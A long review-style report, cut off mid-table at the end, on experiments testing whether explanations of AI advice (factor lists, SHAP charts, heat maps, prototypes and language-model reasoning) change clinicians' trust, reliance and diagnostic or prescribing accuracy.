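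28% = 10% + 13 (lactate) + 10 (blood pressure) − 5 (age)

A real model may have dozens of inputs and far too many orders to try one by one, so the software uses faster calculations or estimates.

Clinicians usually see the scores as bars. In the chart tested in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023), the length of a bar shows the size of a contribution, its colour shows the direction, and the longest bars are at the top. For the patient above, lactate would come first, then blood pressure, then age in the opposite colour. The order could differ for the next patient, because each set of scores applies to only one prediction.

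The scores add up exactly, but they describe only the model's output, not a cause or a mechanism. A drug that lowered lactate might not reduce the risk of death, because high lactate may be a sign of the damage rather than its cause. The chart also doesn't show that low blood pressure matters more when lactate is high, since the single bar of 10 hides the difference between 6 and 14. Nor does it show whether the next step is to give fluid, start a vasopressor or look for the source of the infection.

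The list also depends on the method that produced it. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study with Australian critical care clinicians, looked at what happens when methods explain the same prediction differently. A clinician who sees only one chart cannot know that another method would have ranked a different factor first.

### Sepsis doses with and without a list

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, recruited 86 intensive care doctors with a median of 11 years' clinical experience. Each doctor set hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor for four practice patients, then for 12 patients from a pool of 24 sepsis cases. The advice came from the AI Clinician, which Sivaraman and colleagues later rebuilt for their think-aloud study.

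In the experiment's four arms, doctors saw the patient's data alone, with a plot of the doses other doctors had given similar patients, with the AI's recommended doses, or with those recommended doses and a list of five influential factors. Every doctor worked in all four arms but with different patients, so the researchers could compare the doses different doctors chose for the same patient.

| What doctors saw besides the data | Difference in fluid dose (ml/h) | Difference in vasopressor dose (mcg/kg/min) |
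|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation and five factors | 85 | 0.05 |

The differences are measured from the doses chosen by doctors who saw only the data. Direction is ignored, so 50 ml more and 50 ml less both count as 50, and chance alone would produce some difference. The effect of seeing other doctors' doses could be due to chance, but the effect of the AI's advice is too large to be explained that way, with or without the list. Adding the list to the advice had no measurable further effect on doses. Doctors didn't spend noticeably longer on a case with the list (83 seconds) than with the AI recommendation alone (79 seconds).

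The doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5 on average. Those who gave higher ratings did not stay closer to the AI's doses when they saw the list. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports that clinicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study found the AI more useful and felt more confident when it came with a feature explanation, but it is hard to conclude much from those ratings when higher ratings did not go with closer adherence here.

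### The plausibility paradox

Several of the 86 doctors commented afterwards that the listed factors did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues see a paradox here for designers of explanations. A main attraction of AI is that it can find patterns in large datasets that doctors cannot see. But if doctors judge an explanation by whether it fits what they know of physiology, those patterns will be the hardest to explain convincingly. The researchers think an explanation based on such a pattern would probably not persuade doctors.

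A list of factors could then make good advice look like a mistake just when the AI has detected something the doctor missed. But this experiment is weak evidence for the paradox because of how the researchers made the list. They chose the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average for the state the AI Clinician had assigned them to, rather than using SHAP. A normal sodium level could top the list simply because most patients in that state had normal sodium. So the doctors may have been right that the factors made little sense, even if the AI had detected nothing they missed.

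The researchers also did not compare plausible lists with implausible ones, so they cannot tell whether the implausible factors reduced the list's influence. They suggest other reasons why the list had no effect. The recommendation alone may have moved doctors as far as they were willing to go, the explanation may have been too basic, or doctors may have decided early on whether to read it.

### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit

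A list that doesn't make doctors follow more advice could still be valuable if it helped them catch dangerous advice. The same research group studied this in a simulation suite with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive care physicians each treated six simulated patients, setting doses before and after they saw the AI's advice. The researchers had invented all six recommendations, of which four were safe and two were unsafe, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

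Physicians changed their prescription in 105 of the 228 trials (46%). The researchers also asked the physicians whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

| | Unsafe advice (76 trials) | Safe advice (152 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Would stop it or ask for a senior or second opinion | 92% | not reported |

According to the paper's abstract, 92% of physicians rejected unsafe advice, but that figure includes those who would only have asked a colleague. If they are not counted as rejecting the advice, about 13 of the 76 unsafe doses would have gone ahead.

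The physicians could tell the two kinds of advice apart, which the dermatologists in the last section showed little sign of doing. However, the researchers made the unsafe doses extreme so that most intensive care doctors would object to them. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the 83%, because a moderately wrong dose would be harder to spot. Physicians with less than five years' experience in intensive care asked for a second opinion more often than their more experienced colleagues (70% compared with 28%), so a junior doctor working alone at night may be less safe than these figures suggest.

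The physicians also changed their own vasopressor doses more after unsafe advice, by an average of 0.08 mcg/kg/min compared with 0.01 after safe advice. This must be partly because the unsafe recommendations were further from the physicians' initial doses. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion.

None of this shows whether the explanations helped, because every recommendation came with the same four kinds:

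- a description of how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives
- the predicted change in the patient's risk of dying
- the five most important factors
- the three most influential training cases.

No group saw the advice alone, so the only evidence is indirect. It comes from the eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of the 38 physicians.

In an eye-tracking study, Nagendran and colleagues counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe, 37% more than the 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The explanations averaged 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance.

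The study found no evidence that physicians turned to the explanations to check dangerous advice, but it could easily have missed such an effect, so we can't conclude that doctors ignore explanations when they most need them. The increase from 75 to 94 is about a quarter, which would matter if it were real, and the researchers calculated that 19 physicians were probably too few to detect a difference. Festor and colleagues also report that physicians did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin after unsafe advice. Many may have seen at once that an extreme dose was wrong and had no reason to investigate.

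Relative to its size on the screen, the list of factors drew the least attention of the four explanations, about 3.3 times what chance would predict. The training cases drew the most, about 6.1 times, but the physicians rated them only 1.4 out of 4 for usefulness, compared with 3.2 for the explanations in general. Readers may look at something for a long time because it interests them or because they are struggling to understand it.

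### A list beside the wrong antidepressant

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, compared explained and unexplained advice in an online experiment. In it, 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for fictional patients. The researchers judged these choices against the scores of five specialists, who had rated each drug for each patient as 0 (a poor choice), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (the best).

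Each clinician decided five cases without AI and 12 with an AI recommendation, which was the best drug in eight cases and a poor one in four. The recommendation came with either no explanation or one of three kinds: a placebo statement that the advice was based on the patient's diagnostic codes, four features from the patient's history, or prescribing rules written by specialists. One rule was to prefer a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

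| Explanation | Average score with correct advice | Average score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Without any AI advice, clinicians averaged 0.357. Only wrong advice paired with a list of features lowered this average significantly, by 0.28 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a small effect. With correct advice, the list made almost no difference.

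Clinicians scored 0.262 when wrong advice came with a list of factors, the lowest score in the table, and 0.298 when the same advice came without an explanation. That gap could easily be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that the list made wrong advice more harmful. The result is evidence against the idea that a list of factors protects clinicians from bad advice, because those who could see which parts of the history lay behind a poor recommendation chose no better than those who saw only the recommendation.

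Clinicians' opinions of the recommendations were again a poor guide to whether they followed them. Clinicians who reported more familiarity with machine learning tended to find the recommendations more helpful, but those who described themselves as extremely familiar chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar at all.

### A meaningless explanation that raised trust

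In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) gave 32 physicians at a Vienna hospital the records of 59 critically ill patients. For each patient, the physician estimated the chance of survival with intensive care, saw an AI system's estimate and then gave a second estimate. The physicians believed they were working with two different systems, but both gave the same estimates, and the only difference was that one added a graphic of the most influential factors.

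The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the graphic and 0.35 without it. The researchers had expected the graphic to increase the weight, and had planned the study to detect a difference of 0.2. They found a difference of 0.04 in the opposite direction, which could be due to chance. Physicians did not change their estimate in 30% of cases, and when they did, they typically moved about halfway to the advice.

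The physicians who still remembered the two systems did trust the one with the graphic more. In February 2023, eight to 14 months after taking part, they gave it a median of 7 out of 10 for trust, and the other one 4. But the researchers had generated the graphic's values at random, and some of its factors were fictional, so it contained no information about why the system had given its estimate.

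The physicians were therefore right not to give the explained advice more weight, and some of them questioned the factors. We can't tell from the experiment how they would have responded to a genuine attribution. They also rated their trust from memory, many months after the events. Even so, a researcher relying only on the questionnaire would have concluded that a meaningless graphic worked.

### A chart cannot show what the model leaves out

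Wysocki and colleagues tested real SHAP charts in CORONET, a tool that helps clinicians decide whether to admit patients with cancer and COVID-19. Their 23 participants, who included doctors, nurses and pharmacists, decided five cases with only CORONET's score and recommendation. They then decided five more with a SHAP chart and a plot comparing the patient with earlier patients.

Most participants (18 of 23) found the SHAP chart easy to interpret. Their average trust, satisfaction and understanding did not change significantly, but some participants' responses rose while others' fell. When the recommendation matched their own first decision, 22% felt more reassured with the explanation than without it, and 35% felt less reassured.

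In each set of five, the researchers included one patient for whom CORONET would wrongly recommend discharge. Daniel had received chemotherapy three days earlier and had developed kidney problems and tumour lysis syndrome, an emergency in which dying cancer cells release their contents into the blood. CORONET assesses only how severe the COVID-19 is, so it recommended sending him home. Without an explanation, 15 of the 23 participants (65%) agreed to discharge him. Christine also needed admission because of recent chemotherapy, but 11 participants (48%) agreed to discharge her after seeing the charts.

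The difference is four people, and with one patient in each condition, it may only mean that Christine's emergency was easier to recognise. A SHAP chart is badly suited to revealing this kind of error because it can score only the inputs that the model uses, and CORONET was not built to consider cancer emergencies. Every bar on the chart could make medical sense while the reason for admission was missing. To catch the mistake, a clinician would have to think of the emergency independently and notice that the chart left it out.

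Participants who agreed with CORONET decided faster with the charts, in a median of 38 seconds compared with 48 without them. The effect was small, since a randomly chosen decision made with the charts would be faster than one made without them about 59% of the time. Participants who disagreed took longer with the charts (84 seconds compared with 61), but that difference could be due to chance.

Wysocki and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. If so, a clinician who agrees with the advice stops reading the chart after finding a few bars that support it. But everyone saw the charts in the last five cases, when they had had some practice and may have been losing interest, as the researchers acknowledge. The timings are therefore consistent with confirmation bias but only weak evidence for it.

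### What the systematic reviews found

Reviews of this research, which cover all kinds of explanation and not only lists of factors, have also found more support for an effect on trust than on decisions. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) found ten studies that measured how explanations affect clinicians' trust. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each, and 19 of those studies tested explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026) covers explanations of advice about images.

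| Review | Trust and related attitudes | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | 10 studies: 5 higher, 2 mixed, 3 no effect or inconclusive | Not counted |
| Jackson and colleagues | 10 studies: 4 higher, 3 lower, 3 no effect | 13 studies: 5 better, 6 no effect, 2 worse |
| Medical imaging review | 33 assessments: 24 higher, 7 mixed, 1 no effect, 1 lower | 34 studies: 23 better, 4 no change, the rest not broken down here |

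Lower trust is sometimes desirable. In two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, trust fell when the explanation accompanied wrong advice, which is what a good explanation should achieve. In three others, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. The imaging review's count of improvements is also hard to interpret. In one of its examples, diagnostic accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included an explanation, but some or all of that gain may have come from the AI's advice itself.

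Many studies did not measure what clinicians did with the advice. All ten in Rosenbacke and colleagues' review measured trust by asking about it, eight with surveys and two with interviews alone. Jackson and colleagues found that 33 of their 45 studies measured performance, 20 measured attitudes and 18 measured clinicians' actions, such as whether they accepted a recommendation. Only five measured all three. Eight of the 18 measured action as agreement with the AI, and just two looked specifically at agreement with wrong advice.

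The wording of the questions may also favour explanations. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists items that researchers have used to measure trust, including one that asked participants to rate the statement "The application enhances my trust in AI predictions." A clinician who wants to be helpful, or who liked the chart, can agree with this without intending to act differently.

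*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 evaluations in health care. Over 80% of them used methods that explain a model after training, such as SHAP or heat maps. Explanations generally raised trust and confidence in diagnoses, but they often added mental effort and did not fit the way clinicians reason. Studies typically had fewer than 25 clinicians, which makes the evidence even less certain.

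The best estimate of the effect on decisions comes from a meta-analysis that is not limited to medicine. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pools the results of experiments that compared AI advice with and without explanations. About 7,700 participants in total chose among set answers. Explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, and feature attributions improved it by 0.11. If people's accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a gain of 0.11 would be about one extra correct answer in 100.

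Even that may overstate the gain from explanations. The gain was largest, at 0.28, in the experiments that Haag judged to have a high risk of bias. In those with a low risk, it was 0.05, and the true effect could have been zero.

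## Do heat maps and similar cases help clinicians judge advice about images?

A doctor who sees that lactate added 13 points to a patient's predicted risk cannot check that figure. Explanations of advice about images seem more promising because they point to something on the scan that the doctor can look at again. In experiments, marks on the image have made clinicians somewhat more likely to follow correct advice but have done little to stop them following wrong advice.

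### How a heat map is made

An image classifier turns the brightness of every pixel into a score for each diagnosis. The simplest heat map, called a saliency map, colours each pixel by how sensitive the score is to it:

importance of a pixel = size of the change in the score / small change in the pixel's brightness

Suppose brightening one pixel by one unit raises the pneumonia score from 0.700 to 0.704, while brightening another leaves it at 0.700. The first pixel gets an importance of 0.004 and the other gets zero. The software can compute the importance of every pixel at once, using the same calculation that trains the network, instead of changing the pixels one by one.

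Saliency maps tend to be speckled, so many developers use a coarser method called Grad-CAM. The later layers of a network contain many small grids, often about 7 by 7 cells, each showing where a learned pattern appears in the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly the score depends on it, adds them together and stretches the sum over the image as a smooth patch of colour.

Adding the grids together discards which patterns they recorded. A red patch at the base of a lung may mean the network detected the cloudy tissue of pneumonia, but a chest tube in the same place could produce the same patch. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, describe the problem as seeing "where" the model focused but not "what" it focused on. They also cite research in which many heat-map methods produced pictures that did not depend on the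 model they were meant to explain.

### Explanations that compare images

A neural network summarises each image as a long list of numbers. Software chooses similar cases to show a doctor by finding the training images whose lists are closest to the new image's list. But two chest X-rays may have similar lists because both patients have pneumonia or because both were lying down, and the doctor can't tell which from the display.

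Prototype models build the comparison into the prediction. Nicolson and colleagues adapted one called ProtoPNet to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. The model stores small patches of training images, called prototypes. It measures how closely some part of the new image resembles each prototype, multiplies each similarity by a weight, and adds up the results. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.9 to one prototype and 0.3 to another (the numbers are made up):

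score for 28–30 weeks = 0.9 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.1

score for 32–34 weeks = 0.9 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.5

The model estimates a gestational age of 28–30 weeks. The explanation shows the prototypes beside the matching parts of the new image. Those similarities produced the score, so the explanation describes the real calculation, whereas similar cases that software looks up afterwards may not. But the full calculation can be too long to display. Nicolson and colleagues' model had 65 prototypes, and they removed weak weights until the four on the screen accounted for 80% of its reasoning on average. A sonographer looking at two matching patches still has to guess which features made the model score them as similar.

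### Heat maps that revealed a biased model

If heat maps protect clinicians from bad advice, they should do so when they highlight something plainly irrelevant. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a test of this by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023). They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions, including chest X-rays, of real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer keep blood gases at safe levels. An AI model rated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

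Some of the ratings came from a reasonably accurate model. Others came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. They had trained that model to predict age and presented it as a pneumonia detector. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. On one X-ray, the heat map highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and spine, which are outside the lungs. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it.

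The release does not give the result for the biased models with heat maps, which comes from AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | | about 73% |
| Standard model | +2.9 | about 76% |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | about 77% |
| Biased model | −11.3 | about 62% |
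| Biased model with heat maps | about −9 | about 64% |

The heat maps recovered about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased models, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Even if the gain was real, clinicians who could see that a model was relying on bones still did far worse than clinicians with no AI.

Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both what a heat map is for and what the particular map means. Everyone in the study would have known that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, but to use the map they also had to realise that colour on the spine meant the model had based its rating on the spine, and then discount the rating. A clinician might instead have assumed that the model had found something in the bones that people cannot see. Some models do find useful signals that radiologists miss, so this assumption is not absurd, but a clinician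 who makes it could accept almost any heat map.

With the standard model, heat maps added only 1.5 points to the benefit of the advice. They also added little in an experiment reported in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. The AI's prediction alone raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but that gain was not statistically significant.

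### Arrows for radiologists and other doctors

Marks on an image may be more useful to doctors who are less practised at reading such images. For *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) recruited 106 radiologists and 117 doctors from internal and emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have much less training in doing so. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients using written findings and a suggested diagnosis. For half of the patients, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area the diagnosis was based on. Some doctors were told that the advice came from an AI system, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

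With arrows, accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points among the non-radiologists and by 3.4 among the radiologists. Only the non-radiologists' gain was statistically significant, which is why the title refers specifically to doctors who are not specialists in the task. But the gains differ by only about two points, and that difference was not tested for significance. The radiologists also had less room to improve, and the arrows seemed to help them considerably too on the hardest X-ray.

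All the advice in this experiment was correct, so a doctor who accepted all of it without opening an X-ray would have scored 100%. The arrows reduced under-reliance, but the experiment could not have detected any over-reliance they caused. Gaube and colleagues think their participants would also have followed wrong advice, because doctors often did so in an earlier experiment with the same cases. A senior radiologist drew the arrows, so they were also better than many models could produce.

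### A marked region or a past case

A 2022 American experiment compared the two main ways of explaining AI advice about an image. The 220 physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine, read eight chest X-rays with a fictional AI tool called ChestAId. Its advice was right for six patients and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the region that had supposedly informed the diagnosis, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's own.

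| Share of diagnoses that were correct | Box on the image | Comparison with a typical case |
|---|---|---|
| ChestAId right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| ChestAId wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians did clearly better with boxes than with the other explanation when the advice was right. When it was wrong, they failed about three times in four with either explanation, and the 2.5-point difference against boxes could easily be due to chance. If we take both differences at face value, boxes would still be the better choice unless the tool was wrong about more than three quarters of patients. Every physician saw one explanation or the other, so we can't tell whether boxes were better than advice with no explanation.

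ChestAId also showed a confidence level with each answer, chosen at random from 65% to 94% regardless of whether the answer was right. When the advice was correct, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with comparisons only if the stated confidence was high, whereas radiologists did so only if it was low. Perhaps non-radiologists took high confidence as a reason to accept the box, and radiologists looked harder when the stated confidence was low. We can't tell from this experiment, because the researchers also drew tighter boxes and chose more typical comparison cases when the stated confidence was high.

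Physicians spent less time considering advice that came with a box. The researchers measured how quickly a physician's diagnosis aligned with the advice and called this "simple trust", which this report treats as a kind of reliance. It was higher with boxes whether the advice was right or wrong. The type of explanation had no clear effect on how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they felt in their diagnoses.

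The researchers suggest that the measure captures reliance without verification. That is plausible when the advice was wrong, but a quick decision can also mean that a box made the advice easy to check. A radiologist may need only a second to see pneumonia once they know where to look. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* points out that knowing whether people adopted the advice is not enough to tell whether they re-examined the image.

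### Ten clinicians and a model that matched patches

Nicolson and colleagues tested their prototype model on nine sonographers and one trainee doctor in obstetrics. Sonographers normally estimate gestational age, or how far a pregnancy has progressed, by measuring the fetus and consulting a growth chart. In this study, participants had to judge it from the look of the head, which sonographers are not trained to do. They estimated the age in 65 images on their own, then with the model's prediction, and finally with the prediction and its prototypes, with at least a day between stages.

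| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Appropriate reliance | | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The prediction helped a great deal. Of the changes between the last two columns, only the rise in confidence was statistically significant, and doing the task a third time may explain some of it. The model's mean error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better by copying its predictions.

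Individual results varied widely around the average. Adding prototypes reduced the mean error of six participants, by up to 7.1 days, and increased that of the other four, by up to 4.6 days. Some of these changes mean little, since two participants stayed within the model's range on every image in both stages and their errors still changed by −1.1 and +0.4 days. But one participant whose error fell by 7.1 days agreed with the model on 98% of images, up from 49%, and wrote that the explanations had improved their trust and understanding. Another wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its predictions. That participant's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days.

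Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve more, whereas the intensive care doctors' ratings did not predict their behaviour well. This may be because the model was so much better than the participants that anyone persuaded by the explanations to follow it more closely would usually improve, whether or not they had learned to recognise its mistakes. Neither experience nor earlier opinions of AI predicted who would benefit.

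Nicolson and colleagues suspect that trust failed to rise because the model's grounds differed from the participants' own (reasoning divergence). One participant was confused that the model used a part of the skull too obscured by ultrasound artefacts to analyse by eye, but added that "maybe the algorithm can". Another couldn't understand why some prototypes came from pregnancies at quite different stages. The researchers had allowed a prototype to count towards several ages, so these prototypes may have been a sound part of the calculation even though they looked wrong.

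### Appropriate reliance when the answer is a number

Measures that sort advice into right and wrong don't suit an age in days, because any cut-off for a "right" estimate would be arbitrary. Nicolson and colleagues instead compare the model with the participant's own first estimate, using two conditions:

- The participant relied on the model: |final − model| < |first − model|
- The model was better: |model − true age| < |first − true age|

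Reliance is appropriate if participants move towards the model's estimate when it is closer to the truth than their own, and do not when it is further away. Failing to move towards a better estimate is under-reliance, and moving towards a worse one is over-reliance. Suppose the true age is 200 days, the participant first says 180, the model estimates 195 and the participant settles on 185. This reliance is appropriate because the participant moved towards a better estimate, although the five-day move corrected only a quarter of the error.

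The measure can also penalise a good decision. If the true value is 200 days, a participant who first estimates 192 is off by 8 days, and a model that estimates 210 is off by 10. Moving to 201 cuts the participant's error to one day, but it counts as over-reliance because the measure depends only on which estimate was closer, and the model's was further off. Splitting the difference is often sensible when two estimates err in opposite directions.

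When shown prototypes, participants under-relied about twice as often as they over-relied. Like other combined scores, the 69% doesn't show that they could tell good predictions from bad.

### Annotated brain scans

Under-reliance was also the main problem in a larger experiment on brain scans. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that it was published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) appears to be an earlier report of the same experiment, since the design and number of participants match. In 2023, 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced readers looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. They read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with an AI prediction, and once with a prediction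 and annotations on the scan. The AI was right about 80% of the scans.

Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. A reader who would have been right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time with this advice. The improvement combines the effects of the prediction and the annotations, and it covers only scans on which the AI was right, so it does not show what annotations do by themselves. The better evidence for annotations is Gaube and colleagues' finding that annotated advice reduced under-reliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans with bleeding. Readers found annotated advice slightly more useful than the prediction alone, but they were not significantly faster with it than without AI.

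The researchers conclude that rejecting correct advice did more damage than accepting wrong advice. This depends partly on how often the AI was right. With correct advice on 40 scans and wrong advice on 10, a reader who rejects 10% of the correct advice makes four errors, and would have to accept 40% of the wrong advice to make as many. A hospital with a less accurate system could find that accepting wrong advice does more damage.

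Under-reliance is common in other imaging tasks too. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals gave their own answers on tasks such as reading knee scans and spinal X-rays before seeing the AI's. AI advice raised accuracy by only two percentage points, and ignoring the AI was a more common and more harmful error than following it too readily.

### When a clinician can check the mark

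The chest X-ray and brain-scan experiments suggest that a mark is most useful when a clinician can look at the marked place and judge the finding independently. A radiologist can examine a boxed area for pneumonia. The sonographers had no comparable skill for judging a fetus's age from a patch of skull, so they could verify little in the prototypes. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of how radiologists judge the spread of cancer, one kind of explanation let them verify individual lesions and so catch the AI's local errors, but it did not let them check how the AI got from the lesions to a cancer stage.

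Marks also give a reader nothing to check when the AI misses an abnormality. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* tested three radiologists on chest X-rays with and without boxes from a detection system. All three were more accurate with boxes when the system had found the abnormality. When it had missed one, two did slightly better with the display, but the third, who had accepted 99% of the correct boxes, dropped from 66.7% accuracy to 16.7%.

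Less expert readers may gain more from being shown where to look, but they are also less able to judge what they find there. In the ChestAId experiment, radiologists distinguished correct from wrong advice more sharply than other physicians did when rating its usefulness. Their expertise did not fully protect them, since wrong advice misled physicians in most cases overall.

A mark on an image can warn a clinician about wrong advice only if it looks different when the advice is wrong. Expert radiologists designed ChestAId's explanations to be realistic and tied their precision to the random confidence figure, so a tight box did not indicate a correct diagnosis. Jabbour and colleagues' biased heat maps did contain a warning, but clinicians mostly failed to act on it. Removing the explanation may sometimes be safer. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in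 Clinical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians in a 2026 dermatology experiment performed best when they saw only the prediction.

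## Do written explanations from language models repair trust or only persuade?

A heat map shows a clinician where to look but not what the model detected there. A language model can give reasons for a diagnosis in words, for example by writing that cloudy lung tissue and a fever point to pneumonia. A clinician can follow an argument like this much more easily than a patch of colour and may spot a faulty step, but a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis is also easy to follow.

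The results of three large experiments seem to conflict on which effect is stronger. Written explanations made medical students more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Step-by-step reasoning made radiologists more accurate overall. In the third experiment, explanations strongly swayed lay people toward both right and wrong answers, while primary care physicians gained at least as much from the AI's prediction alone as from one with an explanation.

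### Students choosing drugs

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, recruited 257 students in the clinical years of a Chinese medical school. Each student chose one of five drugs in each of 15 short cases, for a total of 3,855 decisions. The advice came from the language model GPT-4o, which had picked the right drug for 73.4% of the questions in the question bank. The students averaged 61.7% on similar questions without help.

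Half of the students saw only the recommendation, and half also saw a paragraph of reasoning. One case was a 68-year-old man with high blood fats who had survived a heart attack. The explanation compared his results with the recommended levels and gave reasons for choosing a statin ahead of another type of drug.

Instead of asking for a single answer, the researchers had students spread 100 percentage points over the five drugs, once before the advice and once after it. They paid for each answer by a rule that rewards honesty:

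payment in yuan = 2 − the sum, over the five drugs, of (share of points − truth)²

Truth is 1 for the correct drug and 0 for the others. A student who thinks one drug has a 70% chance of being right and another 30% can expect to earn 1.58 yuan by reporting those probabilities, but only 1.40 by putting 100% on the first drug. After their first answer and before their second, students predicted how much more certain the advice would make them, which the researchers treat as a measure of trust. Students who were due to see explanations predicted a slightly larger increase.

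The main result is the average share of points that students finally gave to the correct drug:

| | No explanation | Explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (73% of cases) | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| AI wrong (27% of cases) | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |

The net gain weights each change by how often it applies:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 4.6 − 1.3 = 3.3 points

If the two changes stayed the same size, explanations would raise students' average accuracy with any AI that was right more than 44% of the time. That gain would be weak evidence about the students' judgement, because explanations also moved their scores closer to what they would get by always putting all 100 points on the AI's choice, which is 100% in the first row and 0% in the second. Students with explanations averaged about 71% overall, below the 73.4% they would have got by copying the AI.

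The effect is clearer when the cases are divided by whether the student's first choice was right.

| First choice | AI advice | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations reduced under-reliance and increased over-reliance by almost the same amount, about 14 points each. The students still benefited overall because, judging by the published averages, cases where the student was wrong and the AI right were at least three times as common as the reverse. Experienced doctors are right more often to begin with, so the balance could be much less favourable for them.

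### How an explanation inflates belief

Khanna and colleagues explain these results with a small change to Bayes' theorem. They assume that the AI recommends the correct drug 73% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other four, so that it recommends any particular wrong drug 6.75% of the time. A recommendation should therefore multiply the odds on a drug by 0.73/0.0675, or 10.8. An explanation adds another factor:

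odds after advice = odds before advice × 10.8 × exp(λ × q)

Here q is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily explanations sway the reader. Suppose a student gives the recommended drug a 30% chance at first. The recommendation alone should raise that to 82%. If λ is 1 and q is 0.7, the explanation then doubles the odds, and the student ends at 90%. For the recommendation alone to justify 90%, the AI would have to be right about 84% of the time.

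The researchers ran this calculation backwards, from each student's change of mind to the accuracy that would have justified it.

| Accuracy implied by students' behaviour | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
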